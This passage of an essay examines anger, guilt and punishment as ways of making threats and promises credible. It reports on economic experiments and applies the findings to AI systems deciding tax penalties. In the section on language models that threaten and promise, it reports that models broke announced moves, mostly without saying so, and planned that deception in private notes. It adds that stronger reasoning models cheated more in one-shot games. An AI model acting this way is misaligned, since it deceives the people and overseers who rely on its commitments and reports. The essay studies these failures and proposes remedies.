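The formula leaves out much of what distinguishes anger. It depends only on the final shares, but people also respond to how those shares came about. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people refuse fewer low offers when a computer generates them, and Armin Falk and colleagues found in 2003 that they refuse fewer when the proposer's only alternative was even less fair. Hirshleifer distinguishes an affection, which is lasting goodwill or ill will towards a person, from a passion, which responds to what the person does. Anger is a passion in this sense, but α stays the same whatever the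 proposer does. The formula also cannot describe someone who insists on more than half, because the lowest acceptable offer stays below 5 however large α becomes.

### Threats that change expectations

People often get angriest when a loss surprises them. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) bases a theory of threats on this. In one example, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If she grabs, he can accept $3 and leave her with $17, or punish her so that both get nothing.

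If he cared only about money, he would always accept. In the model, he also wants to hurt her in proportion to his frustration, which is the gap between what he expected and the best he can still get. He values an outcome at

his money − θ × frustration × her money

where θ (theta) measures how strongly frustration turns into aggression. Suppose he expected her to share. After a grab he can get at most $3 instead of $13, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is above about 0.018. If he expected the grab all along, he has no frustration and takes the $3.

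Making a threat can therefore make it credible. If he threatens to punish a grab and thinks she believes him, he expects her to share, so a grab will make him angry enough to do what he threatened. But the model does not explain why she should believe him. If he thinks she doesn't, he expects the grab and accepts it calmly. The model also reduces anger to disappointment. Its formula implies that a shopkeeper who expects a gang to rob him every Friday would feel no anger, though a real shopkeeper would surely resent the robberies.

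Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the theory on 294 people, who played twenty rounds of such games with changing partners. In half the sessions, second players could send a message, and more than half of their messages contained a threat. In the simpler version of the game, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. When first players grabbed instead, second players who had threatened them punished 43% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had not.

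The second players chose whether to threaten, so those who did may have been more willing to punish from the start. The researchers therefore compared each person's rounds with and without threats, and the difference remained. Even so, people may threaten mainly in the rounds when they mean it. Players who could send messages punished about 30% of grabs, the same as players who could not, although they had planned to punish somewhat more often. Most of those who had threatened backed down when the other player grabbed.

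### What faces reveal

If anger works as a guarantee, an angry face should make a doubtful threat more convincing but add little to a threat that people already believe. Reed, DeScioli and Pinker tested this in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), using an online ultimatum game with a dollar at stake. Reed and DeScioli describe the game in more detail in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (2017). Before making an offer, the proposer saw a written demand and a short video of the supposed responder. The video actually showed an actress trained to look either angry or neutral.

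Some proposers read a demand for half the money, which was easy to believe because people often refuse less than half. Others read a demand for 70%, which was harder to believe because the responder would have to prefer nothing to an equal split. The angry face raised the average offer when the demand was for 70% but made no difference when it was for half.

Reed and DeScioli conclude that anger made the threat more credible. They reason that if an angry face had simply made people more generous, it should have raised offers after both the larger and the smaller demand. But a proposer already willing to give half had no reason to offer more than the smaller demand, so the angry face may have had no room to raise that offer.

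The actress also never had to decide whether to refuse an offer, so the experiment is evidence that people believe an angry face, but not that they are right to. Van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) make this point in *Predictably Angry* and test whether people can tell who will refuse.

For *Predictably Angry*, researchers photographed and filmed students in Tilburg before telling them what game they would play. Each proposer then either offered €2 and kept €7, or offered €5 and kept €4. Of the 69 students who received the low offer, 20 refused it. Observers in Amsterdam later saw pairs of students, one who had refused the low offer and one who had accepted it, and earned money for identifying the refuser. With photographs, they were right 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The version published in 2018 describes this as 10% better than random guessing. With silent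 videos, they were right 51.7% of the time, which could easily be chance.

Observers did better, at about 62% with photographs, when the person who refused was in the angriest quarter of the students. But that group included only seven people who refused. The researchers had measured anger in just 25 of the 69 students, and estimated it for the rest from how asymmetrical their faces were.

Such a weak signal would hardly help a proposer. Since 71% of students accepted the low offer, it earned him about €4.97 on average, compared with €4 for the high one. He should make the high offer only if the chance of a refusal is above 43%. If he judges single faces as accurately as the observers judged pairs, then seeing a face that suggests a refusal should raise his estimate of that chance from 29% to about 33%, or to 40% if he is right 62% of the time. Both estimates are below 43%, so he should make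 the low offer to everyone.

Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment in which players talked before a prisoner's dilemma. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but their smiles did not clearly make their partners cooperate. Other researchers have found that smiles do make partners more likely to cooperate.

Friends and colleagues have more evidence than a photograph provides, since they may have seen a person lose her temper many times. But a calculating person would also benefit from a reputation for punishing cheats, and she could build one by punishing them when people are watching. Collins similarly argues that if cheats fail because people find them out and remember, reputation may matter more than emotional signals.

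### Faked anger and the choice of game

If looking bad-tempered brings better offers, people have a reason to fake a bad temper and avoid the drawbacks of real anger. Biologists call this a green-beard problem, after Richard Dawkins's imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. A mutant with the beard but not the kindness would receive help and give none, and its descendants would spread. Andy Gardner and Stuart West argue that Frank's model of cooperation has this weakness.

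The "red-beard" account defends Frank's view by proposing that one emotion causes both the outward sign and the behaviour. A mutation that stopped people acting on their anger by removing the anger would remove the angry face too. This works only if people can't easily make the face without the feeling, and actors seem able to. When the experimenters in Tilburg asked students to look angry on camera, those who later refused the low offer looked no angrier than those who accepted it, so posed anger didn't help an observer predict who would refuse. Involuntary signs could still be informative, as long as they are harder to fake on average.

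Angry faces may also be reliable signs of anger because showing anger has drawbacks. *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* (Zhang, 2018) proposes that real anger is physically tiring and that a weak man who looks ready to fight may provoke a stronger one to attack him. Zhang knew of no test of whether angrier faces provoke strong men more than weak ones. Collins doubts that faking has serious drawbacks, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy.

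Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, object to the game theory instead. Frank claimed that emotions could make people cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. They reply that this claim is mathematically inconsistent. Suppose that cheating would bring a player an extra £10 but make her feel guilty. If she minds the guilt less than missing out on the £10, she will cheat. If she minds it more, cheating is not better for her overall, so she was never in a prisoner's dilemma.

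In a revised version of Frank's idea, emotions are social signals that help people settle which game they are playing. Emotions can then serve as commitments in an assurance game, where each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does.

Matthijs van Veelen, who also worked on the Tilburg study, defends Frank in *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book* (Cambridge University Press). He argues that researchers have spent decades on the wrong game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at once. Commitment problems arise more easily when one player has to go first. In a trust game, for example, the first player can hand £3 to the second, who receives double. If the second player returns £4 and keeps £2, both gain. If she cares only about money, she will keep all £6, so the first player will hand over nothing. A second player who would hate to rob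 someone who had trusted her can end up richer than a selfish one, because being the kind of person who returns the £4 gets her the investment.

This answers much of Ross and Dumouchel's objection, because guilt openly changes what the second player wants, so nobody has to act against her own preferences. It doesn't solve the problem of faking, because the first player still has to know which kind of person he is dealing with.

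### Substitutes for a temper

An AI system that applies penalties or grants exemptions also needs people to believe what it says it will do. Displays of anger would be a poor guarantee, since an owner can make a chatbot sound furious by typing an instruction. Human anger is useful partly because people cannot simply switch it off when they get a good offer. A substitute for anger has to work even though the system's owner can retrain it or give it new instructions, and even though nobody can yet inspect a large neural network closely enough to be sure how it will behave.

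One option is a published policy that somebody else can enforce. The reasonable-excuse rule has the force of law, so a taxpayer can take HMRC to a tribunal for breaking it. The tribunal compares the decision with the law, and doesn't need to know what the official was thinking or what happened inside a neural network. Retraining the network doesn't change the law. But if a company can rewrite the rules it publishes for its own AI whenever it likes, those rules only announce its current intentions.

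Escrow, in which a third party holds money until someone has kept a promise, also avoids the need to look inside the machine. In the trust game, the second player could deposit £5 with a third party, who gives it back only if she returns £4. She would then gain £1 by keeping everything and £2 by returning the £4. If an AI system plays the second role, the deposit comes from its owner, who can retrain it. But the third party must be able to tell whether the promise was kept. Schelling points out that this is often impossible, as when a country agrees to increase exports "as much as possible". It is easy to check whether a refund arrived by Friday but much harder to check whether a system gave a hospital letter fair consideration.

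Unlike people, computer programs can also make threats and promises believable by letting each other read their code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes games in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before choosing a move. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest example for the prisoner's dilemma, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise cheats.

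Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both submit the copy-checking program, both cooperate and get 3. If only one player submits it, it cheats, and the other player gets at most 1. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch, even though they play only once and neither program has a conscience.

Being able to read code does not guarantee cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states that any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when each player submits a program that always makes that player's equilibrium move. Two programs that always cheat are therefore also in equilibrium. The copy-checking program is also fragile, since one extra space in the other program's code would make it cheat. More flexible programs have also had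 trouble. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing the opponent's code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored the code.

The code of a neural network is mostly billions of numbers, and people could not tell from reading them whether the network will cooperate. A copy-checking program only has to check that two files are identical, which any computer can do. But two copies of the same model may behave differently if their owners give them different instructions, so the check would have to cover the instructions and all the models' other input. The check could detect that an owner had retrained a model but could not prevent it, and public bodies will sometimes need to retrain a model to correct its mistakes.

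A language model could instead write a short program and let that make the decision. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* reports that language models can write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it. Other people could inspect the program even if they could not understand the model that wrote it. They would still need proof that this program was the one running.

Better ways of making commitments can also do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". An extortionist needs to be believed as much as a borrower does. Schelling gives the secret ballot as a case where being unable to make a believable promise protects people. A voter who cannot prove how she voted will find it hard to sell her vote, and others will find it hard to bully her into voting their way. A tax authority that bound itself to penalise every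 late return might deter more people from filing late, but it would also penalise someone who missed the deadline because she was in hospital.

### Language models that threaten and promise

Telling a language model to be angry can change the deals it makes. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) assigned different emotions to models negotiating as buyers or sellers. Angry buyers won larger concessions from sellers but rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers won the smallest concessions and closed the most deals. The angry buyers resemble hot-tempered responders whose proposers have offered too little. Their anger moved the sellers, but not enough to make up for their own reluctance to agree. Others can learn something about a person from their temper, but these buyers' anger came from an instruction that the owner could delete before the next negotiation.

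Promises from language models are not very reliable either. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models in six games, each played once, in which players publicly announced a move but could then make a different one. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. That figure includes departures that helped the other players, so it is not a rate of selfish cheating. Most of the models, when they broke a promise, usually did not say so anywhere in their output.

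In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models played in groups for ten rounds and wrote a private plan before each announcement. When they did something other than what they had announced, they had usually already written it in the plan. Where deception was most common, this was true in over 90% of cases. The result is compatible with the earlier finding, since a model may leave its intention unstated until someone asks for a plan.

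The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another, so a good record in one game was a poor guide to its behavior in others. We would expect a guilt-prone person to carry some reluctance to break promises from one situation to the next, which makes her reputation useful. Some models also treated announcements as binding while others treated them as non-binding, which led to unequal payoffs from the first round to the last.

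More capable models may need outside guarantees even more than weaker ones. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 study that compared repeated play, reputation, mediators and binding contracts as ways of getting language models to cooperate. In that study, models with stronger reasoning cheated more readily when they played only once.

A model can also fail to keep a promise without any temptation to cheat. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that a model has no means of keeping, such as a promise to remember something when it has no memory between conversations. Guilt would not help here, because the model could never have kept the promise. Requiring it to check a list of what it can and cannot do before it promises anything seems a better remedy.

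Other failures concern who can cancel a promise. Schelling observed that a threat works only if its target cannot cancel it, whereas the recipient of a promise can. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether language models respect this in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises even after the recipient had released them. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone told them to directly. Nearly all the models reinstated a cancelled promise on a bystander's word.

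The remedy was a rule about who may release the model from a promise, and a ledger of what the model had promised and to whom. The chats were scripted, so the ledger has not been tested with people who are trying to trick the model. But it does some of what a conscience does, without any feeling. If an AI system at HMRC gave a taxpayer until 30 June to send a hospital letter, the ledger would record that the extension was promised to her, and a message from another department would not be enough to cancel it.

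## Guilt, repair and whether a machine can be punished

A ledger can record what an AI system has promised a taxpayer, but somebody still has to put things right if the system breaks the promise. Guilt often moves people to do this. People who feel guilty see their own act as wrong, are less inclined to repeat it, and want to apologise and compensate the person they harmed, which lets others trust them again. An official who felt guilty about fining the woman in hospital despite her extension might cancel the penalty, write to apologise, and check the ledger next time.

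Shame often accompanies guilt, but it concerns the person more than the act. As the philosopher Richard Joyce puts it, someone who lies may feel guilty about the lie and ashamed of being a liar. Guilt tends to make people repair the damage, while shame tends to make them hide.

### Guilt in the laboratory

*Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared guilt and shame in 42 people. Each participant estimated numbers of dots alongside three others. If anyone got it wrong, the experimenters led the participant to believe that a stranger received a painful electric shock. The participant could then give the stranger tokens as compensation. There was no stranger, and the experimenters had fixed the results in advance.

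Participants paid more for outcomes that made them feel guiltier or more ashamed, but the association was about twice as strong for guilt (0.22) as for shame (0.10). They rated their feelings only after the game, so their memory of what they had paid may have influenced the ratings. The formula that best fitted their payments was

compensation = κ × (harm ÷ number of people at fault) + η

where κ (kappa) measures how strongly someone responds to harm and η (eta) is what they pay in any case. Take a person with a κ of 2 and an η of 1. If she alone caused a shock of strength 4, she pays 9 tokens. If all four players got it wrong, she pays only 3. A wrong tax penalty may likewise involve a software supplier, a caseworker and a manager, and each of them may feel responsible for only a share of it.

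People can also avoid guilt by not finding out what they have done. *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (Molho, 2025) summarises an experiment in which 7,978 people in 20 countries divided money between themselves and strangers. Some saw how each option would affect the stranger. Others could look this up for free or choose without looking. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* (2025), 60% of the informed group chose the option better for the stranger, compared with 41% of those who could stay ignorant. Telling people their choice would be public made almost no difference.

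The experimenters varied information, not guilt. Someone who cared about the stranger but never felt guilty would also choose better if she knew the facts. The best evidence that guilt influenced people's choices is that information made more difference to those who were more prone to guilt than to shame.

Making people feel guilty about something else has less reliable effects. Kjell and Thompson (2013), in *Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour*, assigned 95 students to write about a guilty memory, a joyful one or an ordinary day before playing ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Those who wrote about guilt did not cooperate significantly more. In an earlier study by Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au, a similar task made uncooperative people more cooperative, but only for the first ten of forty rounds. Perhaps this is to be expected, since cooperating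 with a stranger in a game does nothing for the person they wronged.

### Why punishment works better on the guilty

In the Zurich experiments, some punished free riders may have taken revenge on cooperators. Hopfensitz and Reuben, in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, studied what stops people from retaliating. In their game, the first player could give up 50 points so that the second received 300. The second player could then return 150 points, which left both with 250, or return only 50 or nothing. The first player could punish the second by giving up one point for every four removed. The second could retaliate at the same rate, and they could continue taking turns until one of them stopped or ran out of points.

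About two-thirds of the players who returned less than 150 points were punished, and 40% of punished players retaliated. Punishment made people angry even when they had behaved selfishly. But angry players who also felt guilty retaliated less often than those who did not (p = 0.02). Hopfensitz and Reuben estimate that retaliation would have been about 70% more frequent if the guilty players had behaved like the others.

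Everyone played a second time with a new partner. Punished players who had felt guilty returned 50 points more than before, while those who had not felt guilty returned 9 points less. With so few punished players, a difference of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The players also reported their own feelings, and those who felt guilty may have been kinder to begin with.

Selfish players felt about equally guilty whether or not anyone punished them, so punishment did not seem to create the guilt. A fine may therefore change the behaviour of someone who already thinks she did wrong, but only annoy someone who doesn't. A machine that never gets angry doesn't need guilt to stop it from retaliating, though its owner may well contest the penalty.

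### Guilt that spreads through a population

In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023), Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han tested whether guilt can survive among simple software agents. They published a later version of the paper as *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025). The agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner for ten rounds. In one version of the game, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2.

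Each defection raises an agent's guilt by one. When the guilt reaches a threshold, G, the agent has to give up some of its payoff to reduce it. The simulations include only agents with an infinite threshold, who never feel guilty, and agents with a threshold of zero, who feel guilty after a single defection.

Some guilt-prone agents start cooperating once they feel guilty, while others accept the penalty that guilt imposes and keep defecting. Their guilt can be non-social, felt whatever the partner is like, or social, felt only if the partner also feels guilty after defecting. Agents with social guilt take an extra penalty, called a "social cost", to find out whether the partner does. The most successful guilt-prone strategy is DGCS, whose letters stand for defecting, feeling guilty, switching to cooperation and being social.

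If guilt costs 2 points and checking on the partner is free, the rules give these totals over ten rounds:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGCS | DGCS | 7 | 7 |
| DGCS | Defector without guilt | 0 | 0 |
| Same, but with non-social guilt | Defector without guilt | −11 | 18 |
| DGCS | Defector who feels social guilt but never reforms | −11 | −2 |

When an agent with non-social guilt plays against a defector, it starts cooperating after the first round, and the defector then exploits it nine times. DGCS, a strategy with social guilt, avoids this because it feels no guilt towards a partner who feels none.

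The size of the guilt penalty also matters. If it were only half a point, the defector who never reforms would end with 13 points against DGCS, while two DGCS agents would have 8.5 each, so an agent would do better to accept the penalty and keep cheating. In general, guilt has to take away at least as many points as cooperating does if it is to favour agents who reform over those who don't.

Guilt also fails if feeling it or checking for it costs too many points. In this version of the game, DGCS has the advantage over defectors without guilt only if the cost of guilt plus eleven times the social cost is less than 9. If guilt costs 2 points, the social cost must be below about 0.64.

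Agents tend to copy others who score well. When everyone plays everyone, cooperation peaks where guilt lowers an agent's score by about as much as cooperating does. If guilt lowers it more, agents that always cooperate tend to replace DGCS agents because they lose no points to guilt, and defectors then exploit these cooperators. Non-social guilt never spreads.

Guilt-prone strategies do better when agents meet only their neighbours. On a grid where each agent had four neighbours and social costs were low, DGCS dominated at guilt costs from about 1 to 8. In networks with a few highly connected agents, even non-social guilt became common when cooperation brought larger benefits, because guilt-prone agents formed clusters that partly protected them from defectors.

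These agents punish themselves and reform, but they don't repair anything, because the points they give up disappear instead of going to the injured partner. They also don't work out that they have done wrong, because the programmers count every defection as wrong. The agents never defect by accident and can't fake guilt.

Faked guilt is a serious problem outside the simulation. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock points out that for a present-day chatbot "it's basically free" to say sorry. The simulation's result depends on guilt carrying a loss that others can check. A deposit from the owner, paid to the victim when the system does wrong, would impose such a loss and repair some of the damage.

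### An aversion to being ahead

Another approach builds something like guilt into what an agent learns to want. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues used it for learning agents, which adjust their behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They took the formula for disliking unequal shares, including the part that applies to someone who has more than others:

own payoff − β × (own payoff − other's payoff)

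Here β (beta) sets how much utility an agent loses for each point it is ahead of the other. If one agent gets 8, the other gets 2 and β is 0.5, the richer agent's utility is 8 − 0.5 × 6, or 5. It learns from a reward of 5 instead of 8, which weakens its incentive to repeat a lopsided gain.

A β of 0.5 isn't quite enough to make the richer agent share. If it gave away 3 points, both agents would have 5 and its utility would still be 5. With a β of 0.6, sharing would raise its utility from 4.4 to 5.

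This version of guilt discourages some selfish behaviour and can encourage the agent to compensate others, but it doesn't depend on whether the agent did anything wrong. An agent that gets ahead by working harder incurs the same penalty as one that gets ahead by stealing. An agent that steals from a richer one and remains poorer incurs no penalty under this term. The formula would also be little use to a system that decides tax penalties, which takes no share of the money and so is never ahead of the people it wrongs.

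### A robot that restricts itself

Military robots can do irreversible harm. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, used a numerical version of guilt to change a robot's behaviour during a mission. They designed the adaptor to work alongside an "ethical governor", which Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) describe in detail in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. Before the robot fires, the governor checks each proposed use of force against rules based on the laws of war. For example, it would block an attack on a target next to a protected cultural site. The adaptor responds to what happens after the robot fires.

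Moral Machines' *Guilty robots make it into NYT* (2009) quotes a newspaper account of how a robot's guilt was meant to work. The robot assesses the damage it has done, and its guilt rises if it has killed civilians or damaged their property. As the guilt rises, the robot may switch to weapons less likely to harm bystanders, or refuse to fight. According to Barker's *Robotic Guilt*, the trigger is a gap between the damage the robot expected from a weapon and the damage the weapon did. If the gap is too large, the robot stops using that weapon.

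The adaptor reproduces the part of guilt that makes people hesitate to repeat an act, but it does not apologise to the victims or compensate them. If Barker's description is complete, the adaptor also misses some of the worst cases. A strike that killed as many civilians as the robot predicted would add no guilt, whereas a person could feel terrible about harm she had fully expected.

A tax authority could easily apply the basic idea. It could count how often its system's penalties turn out to be wrong, and send all cases of that type to human officials once the count passed a limit. This would not require anything resembling an emotion. But if it counted only successful appeals, it would miss people who were too ill or discouraged to appeal. Like the participants who chose not to look, it could avoid learning about the harm. It would also need to check a random sample of penalties that nobody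 had challenged.

Later work, such as the 2025 simulations, has mostly added detail about when guilt can spread. Researchers can now also look for guilt among a language model's emotion vectors instead of programming it in.

### The wish to punish a machine

Even if a system limits itself after a mistake, its victims may want someone to suffer for what happened. In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher called the lack of a suitable target for this wish the "retribution gap". A machine can cause harm without being culpable, and its makers may have done nothing to deserve the punishment people want.

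*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) describes two replies to Danaher. Steven Kraaijeveld argues that people can control their wish for retribution. Henrik Sætra argues that a conflict between public intuitions and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises institutions. He also holds that people who choose to deploy a system they can't understand or control are responsible for what it does. If he is right, there may often be a culprit.

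To find out whether people really want to punish machines, Lima and colleagues surveyed 3,315 people in the United States. Each read about an AI program, a robot or a human being who caused harm in medicine or war. The average ratings, on scales from 0 to 3, were:

| | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of the act | 0.54 | 1.92 |

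People who read about a machine also rated what punishing it would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. They doubted that punishment would satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine (−0.75), though they thought the machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They answered these questions just before saying how much punishment the machine deserved, and they still wanted some.

Many participants wanted no punishment for the machine, and those who expected punishment to deter it tended to want more (a correlation of 0.34). Averaging such divided answers could make individual participants seem to contradict themselves. But Lima and colleagues report that most participants did want to punish the machine even though they doubted that this would achieve retribution or deterrence. How much people wanted to punish the machine was unrelated to whether they thought it could reform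 (a correlation of −0.02), which suggests that they didn't use "punish" just to mean repairing a faulty system.

People also sometimes punish computers, even when doing so costs them money. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a fund. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less, although they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it. This resembles refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game, and anger may explain both.

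### Whether people see a guilty mind

In law, a "guilty mind" is the knowledge or intention that makes a harmful act culpable, not a feeling of guilt. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) examined whether people ascribe such a mind to machines. Each of 513 people read about "Jarvis", who used a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether many people or nobody became ill, which depended on the weather.

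Stuart and Kneer's participants judged the act about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. Their judgments depended much more on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer also asked them whether Jarvis knew in the ordinary sense or only "knew" in quotation marks. According to Ungless and colleagues, participants agreed that the robot really knew, though they generally blamed the human more.

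This seems to conflict with the low awareness ratings in the survey by Lima and colleagues. The results may differ because half of the versions about Jarvis stated outright that he knew. The experiment therefore shows that people will accept such a statement about a robot, but it is weaker evidence that they would assume a robot knew without being told.

### Repayment, correction and liability

If a computer wrongly fines the woman in hospital £100, she needs her money back and an explanation. Someone also needs to find other people in her position and correct the fault for future taxpayers. Guilt might lead a conscientious official to do all of this, but institutions can also assign each job to someone.

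A compensation fund would pay victims without requiring them to find a culprit, but it can remove the incentive to be careful. Suppose a hundred firms contribute equally to a fund for everyone their AI systems harm. One of them could prevent £50,000 of harm by spending £10,000 on testing, but the testing would save it only £500 in contributions. If it had to pay for all the harm itself, the testing would be well worth the cost. The fund could reduce this problem by charging more to firms with worse records.

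Correcting the system can change every later decision at once, which an official's guilt cannot do. But it doesn't help people the system has already harmed unless someone reopens their cases. A correction can also introduce new mistakes, so the authority would have to test it on old cases, including some that the system had decided correctly.

Making the owner liable gives someone a reason to do both. Ungless and colleagues mention a recent civil case in which Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. The ruling held the airline as responsible for the chatbot as for its website. Some legal scholars would go further and let courts hold AI systems themselves liable, but critics object that companies could then shift the blame to a machine with no money. The survey participants mostly opposed letting machines own assets. Liability would probably work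 less well against a public body than against a company, since taxpayers would pay any fine.

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch propose naming in advance a "responsible person" who would be liable for an AI system's crimes. This would give the courts someone to punish, but it might not satisfy victims. Christina Mulligan argues that people can't simply choose to get satisfaction from punishing someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. Deleting the system might not satisfy victims either, if they don't think deletion harms it.

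Ungless and colleagues call this possible shortfall a "satisfaction gap" and say that researchers know very little about its size. In the survey by Lima and colleagues, participants also held the machines' makers and users responsible and thought that they too deserved punishment. The survey did not test whether punishing a manufacturer would reduce the wish to punish its machine. If it would not, a victim could get her money back, see the fault corrected and the owner fined, and still feel that the wrong had gone unpunished.

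## What brain damage and psychopathy show about feeling in moral judgment

The emotions described so far mostly move people to act on judgments they have already made, for example that a free rider deserves to lose money or that a victim deserves an apology. Some psychologists and philosophers argue that people also need emotions to judge well. If they are right, an official who felt nothing might recite all four steps of the reasonable-excuse test and still apply them badly.

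Much of the evidence comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a low, central region behind the forehead that brings emotional value into decisions. Most of the rest comes from research on psychopathy, a personality disorder in which people feel little guilt or empathy.

### Somatic markers and the Iowa gambling task

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes asking a patient with vmPFC damage to choose between two dates for his next appointment. The man could reason well, but he couldn't stop reasoning and decide. For almost half an hour, he listed reasons for and against each date, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio finally suggested the second date, the man agreed at once.

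Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "bodily"). Suppose an official refuses an excuse, a tribunal overturns the decision, and the official feels embarrassed, with a hot face and a knot in the stomach. The vmPFC stores a link between that kind of case and that bodily state. A similar excuse later brings back part of the state, in the body or only in the brain areas that represent it, so the official feels uneasy about refusing before thinking through the arguments. This unease is the marker, and it leads people to drop some options early and look harder at others, so they have less to deliberate about. Damasio thinks that markers can also work without people noticing them.

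Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. Over ten cards, the decks pay as follows:

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
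| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Nobody tells the players this. Healthy players tend to prefer A and B at first because of the bigger wins, then move to C and D. Patients with vmPFC damage keep going back to A and B.

In 1997, Bechara and colleagues measured how much ten healthy players and six patients sweated before each choice, and regularly asked them what they understood about the game. The healthy players began to avoid decks A and B, and to sweat more when about to choose from them, before they could say that the decks were bad. The patients never developed this sweating response. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them, while three healthy players chose well without ever fully working it out.

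Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected in 2004 that the players may have known more than they said, because the original researchers had asked only broad questions. Maia and McClelland asked 20 healthy players to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify their choices, and many could identify the good decks before they consistently chose them. If the earlier players knew as much, the game is poor evidence that bodily signals guide people before conscious knowledge does.

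Players may also have been sweating because of the size of the stakes, since decks A and B have the largest wins and losses as well as the worst totals. In 2002, Ian Tomb and colleagues rearranged the payoffs so that the good decks had the largest wins and losses. Players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, but still chose them.

Even the patients' poor results may not be due to missing markers. The first cards in decks A and B carry no losses, so players have to give up an early preference for them. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah moved some losses to the start in 2005, patients with vmPFC damage did about as well as healthy players. The patients may find it hard to change a preference once they have formed it. That could also explain why three patients in the original experiment kept choosing decks they knew were bad, which is otherwise that experiment's best evidence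 that knowledge alone is not enough.

### Harming one person to save several

The gambling task involves only the player's own money. To study moral decisions, Koenigs, Young and colleagues presented 50 imaginary situations to six patients with vmPFC damage, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people (*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, 2007). Interviews and reports from relatives indicated that all six patients had lost much of their capacity for empathy and embarrassment, and five had lost most of their capacity for guilt. The patients' general intelligence was largely intact.

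Some situations involved harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The patients answered these like everyone else. Others involved harm that people find more upsetting to imagine, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Healthy people disagreed with one another about 13 of these. In those 13, the odds that a patient would agree to do the harm were 4.7 times those of a healthy person. If a healthy person had a 30% chance of agreeing, a patient would have about a 67% chance.

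In eight other situations, there was no good reason for the harm. In one, a parent could abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Every patient refused in all eight, although a separate group of healthy people had rated these acts about as upsetting as the 13 disputed ones. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they had learned, such as not harming people and saving as many lives as possible. These rules agree about the baby but conflict about the man on the bridge. On this account, people can reject an obvious wrong without much feeling, and emotion matters most when rules conflict.

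When a tax return is late because the taxpayer forgot, an official only has to apply the rule. But when deciding whether "special circumstances" justify a lower penalty, the official has to weigh equal treatment against hardship, and someone without much sympathy may weigh them differently from other officials.

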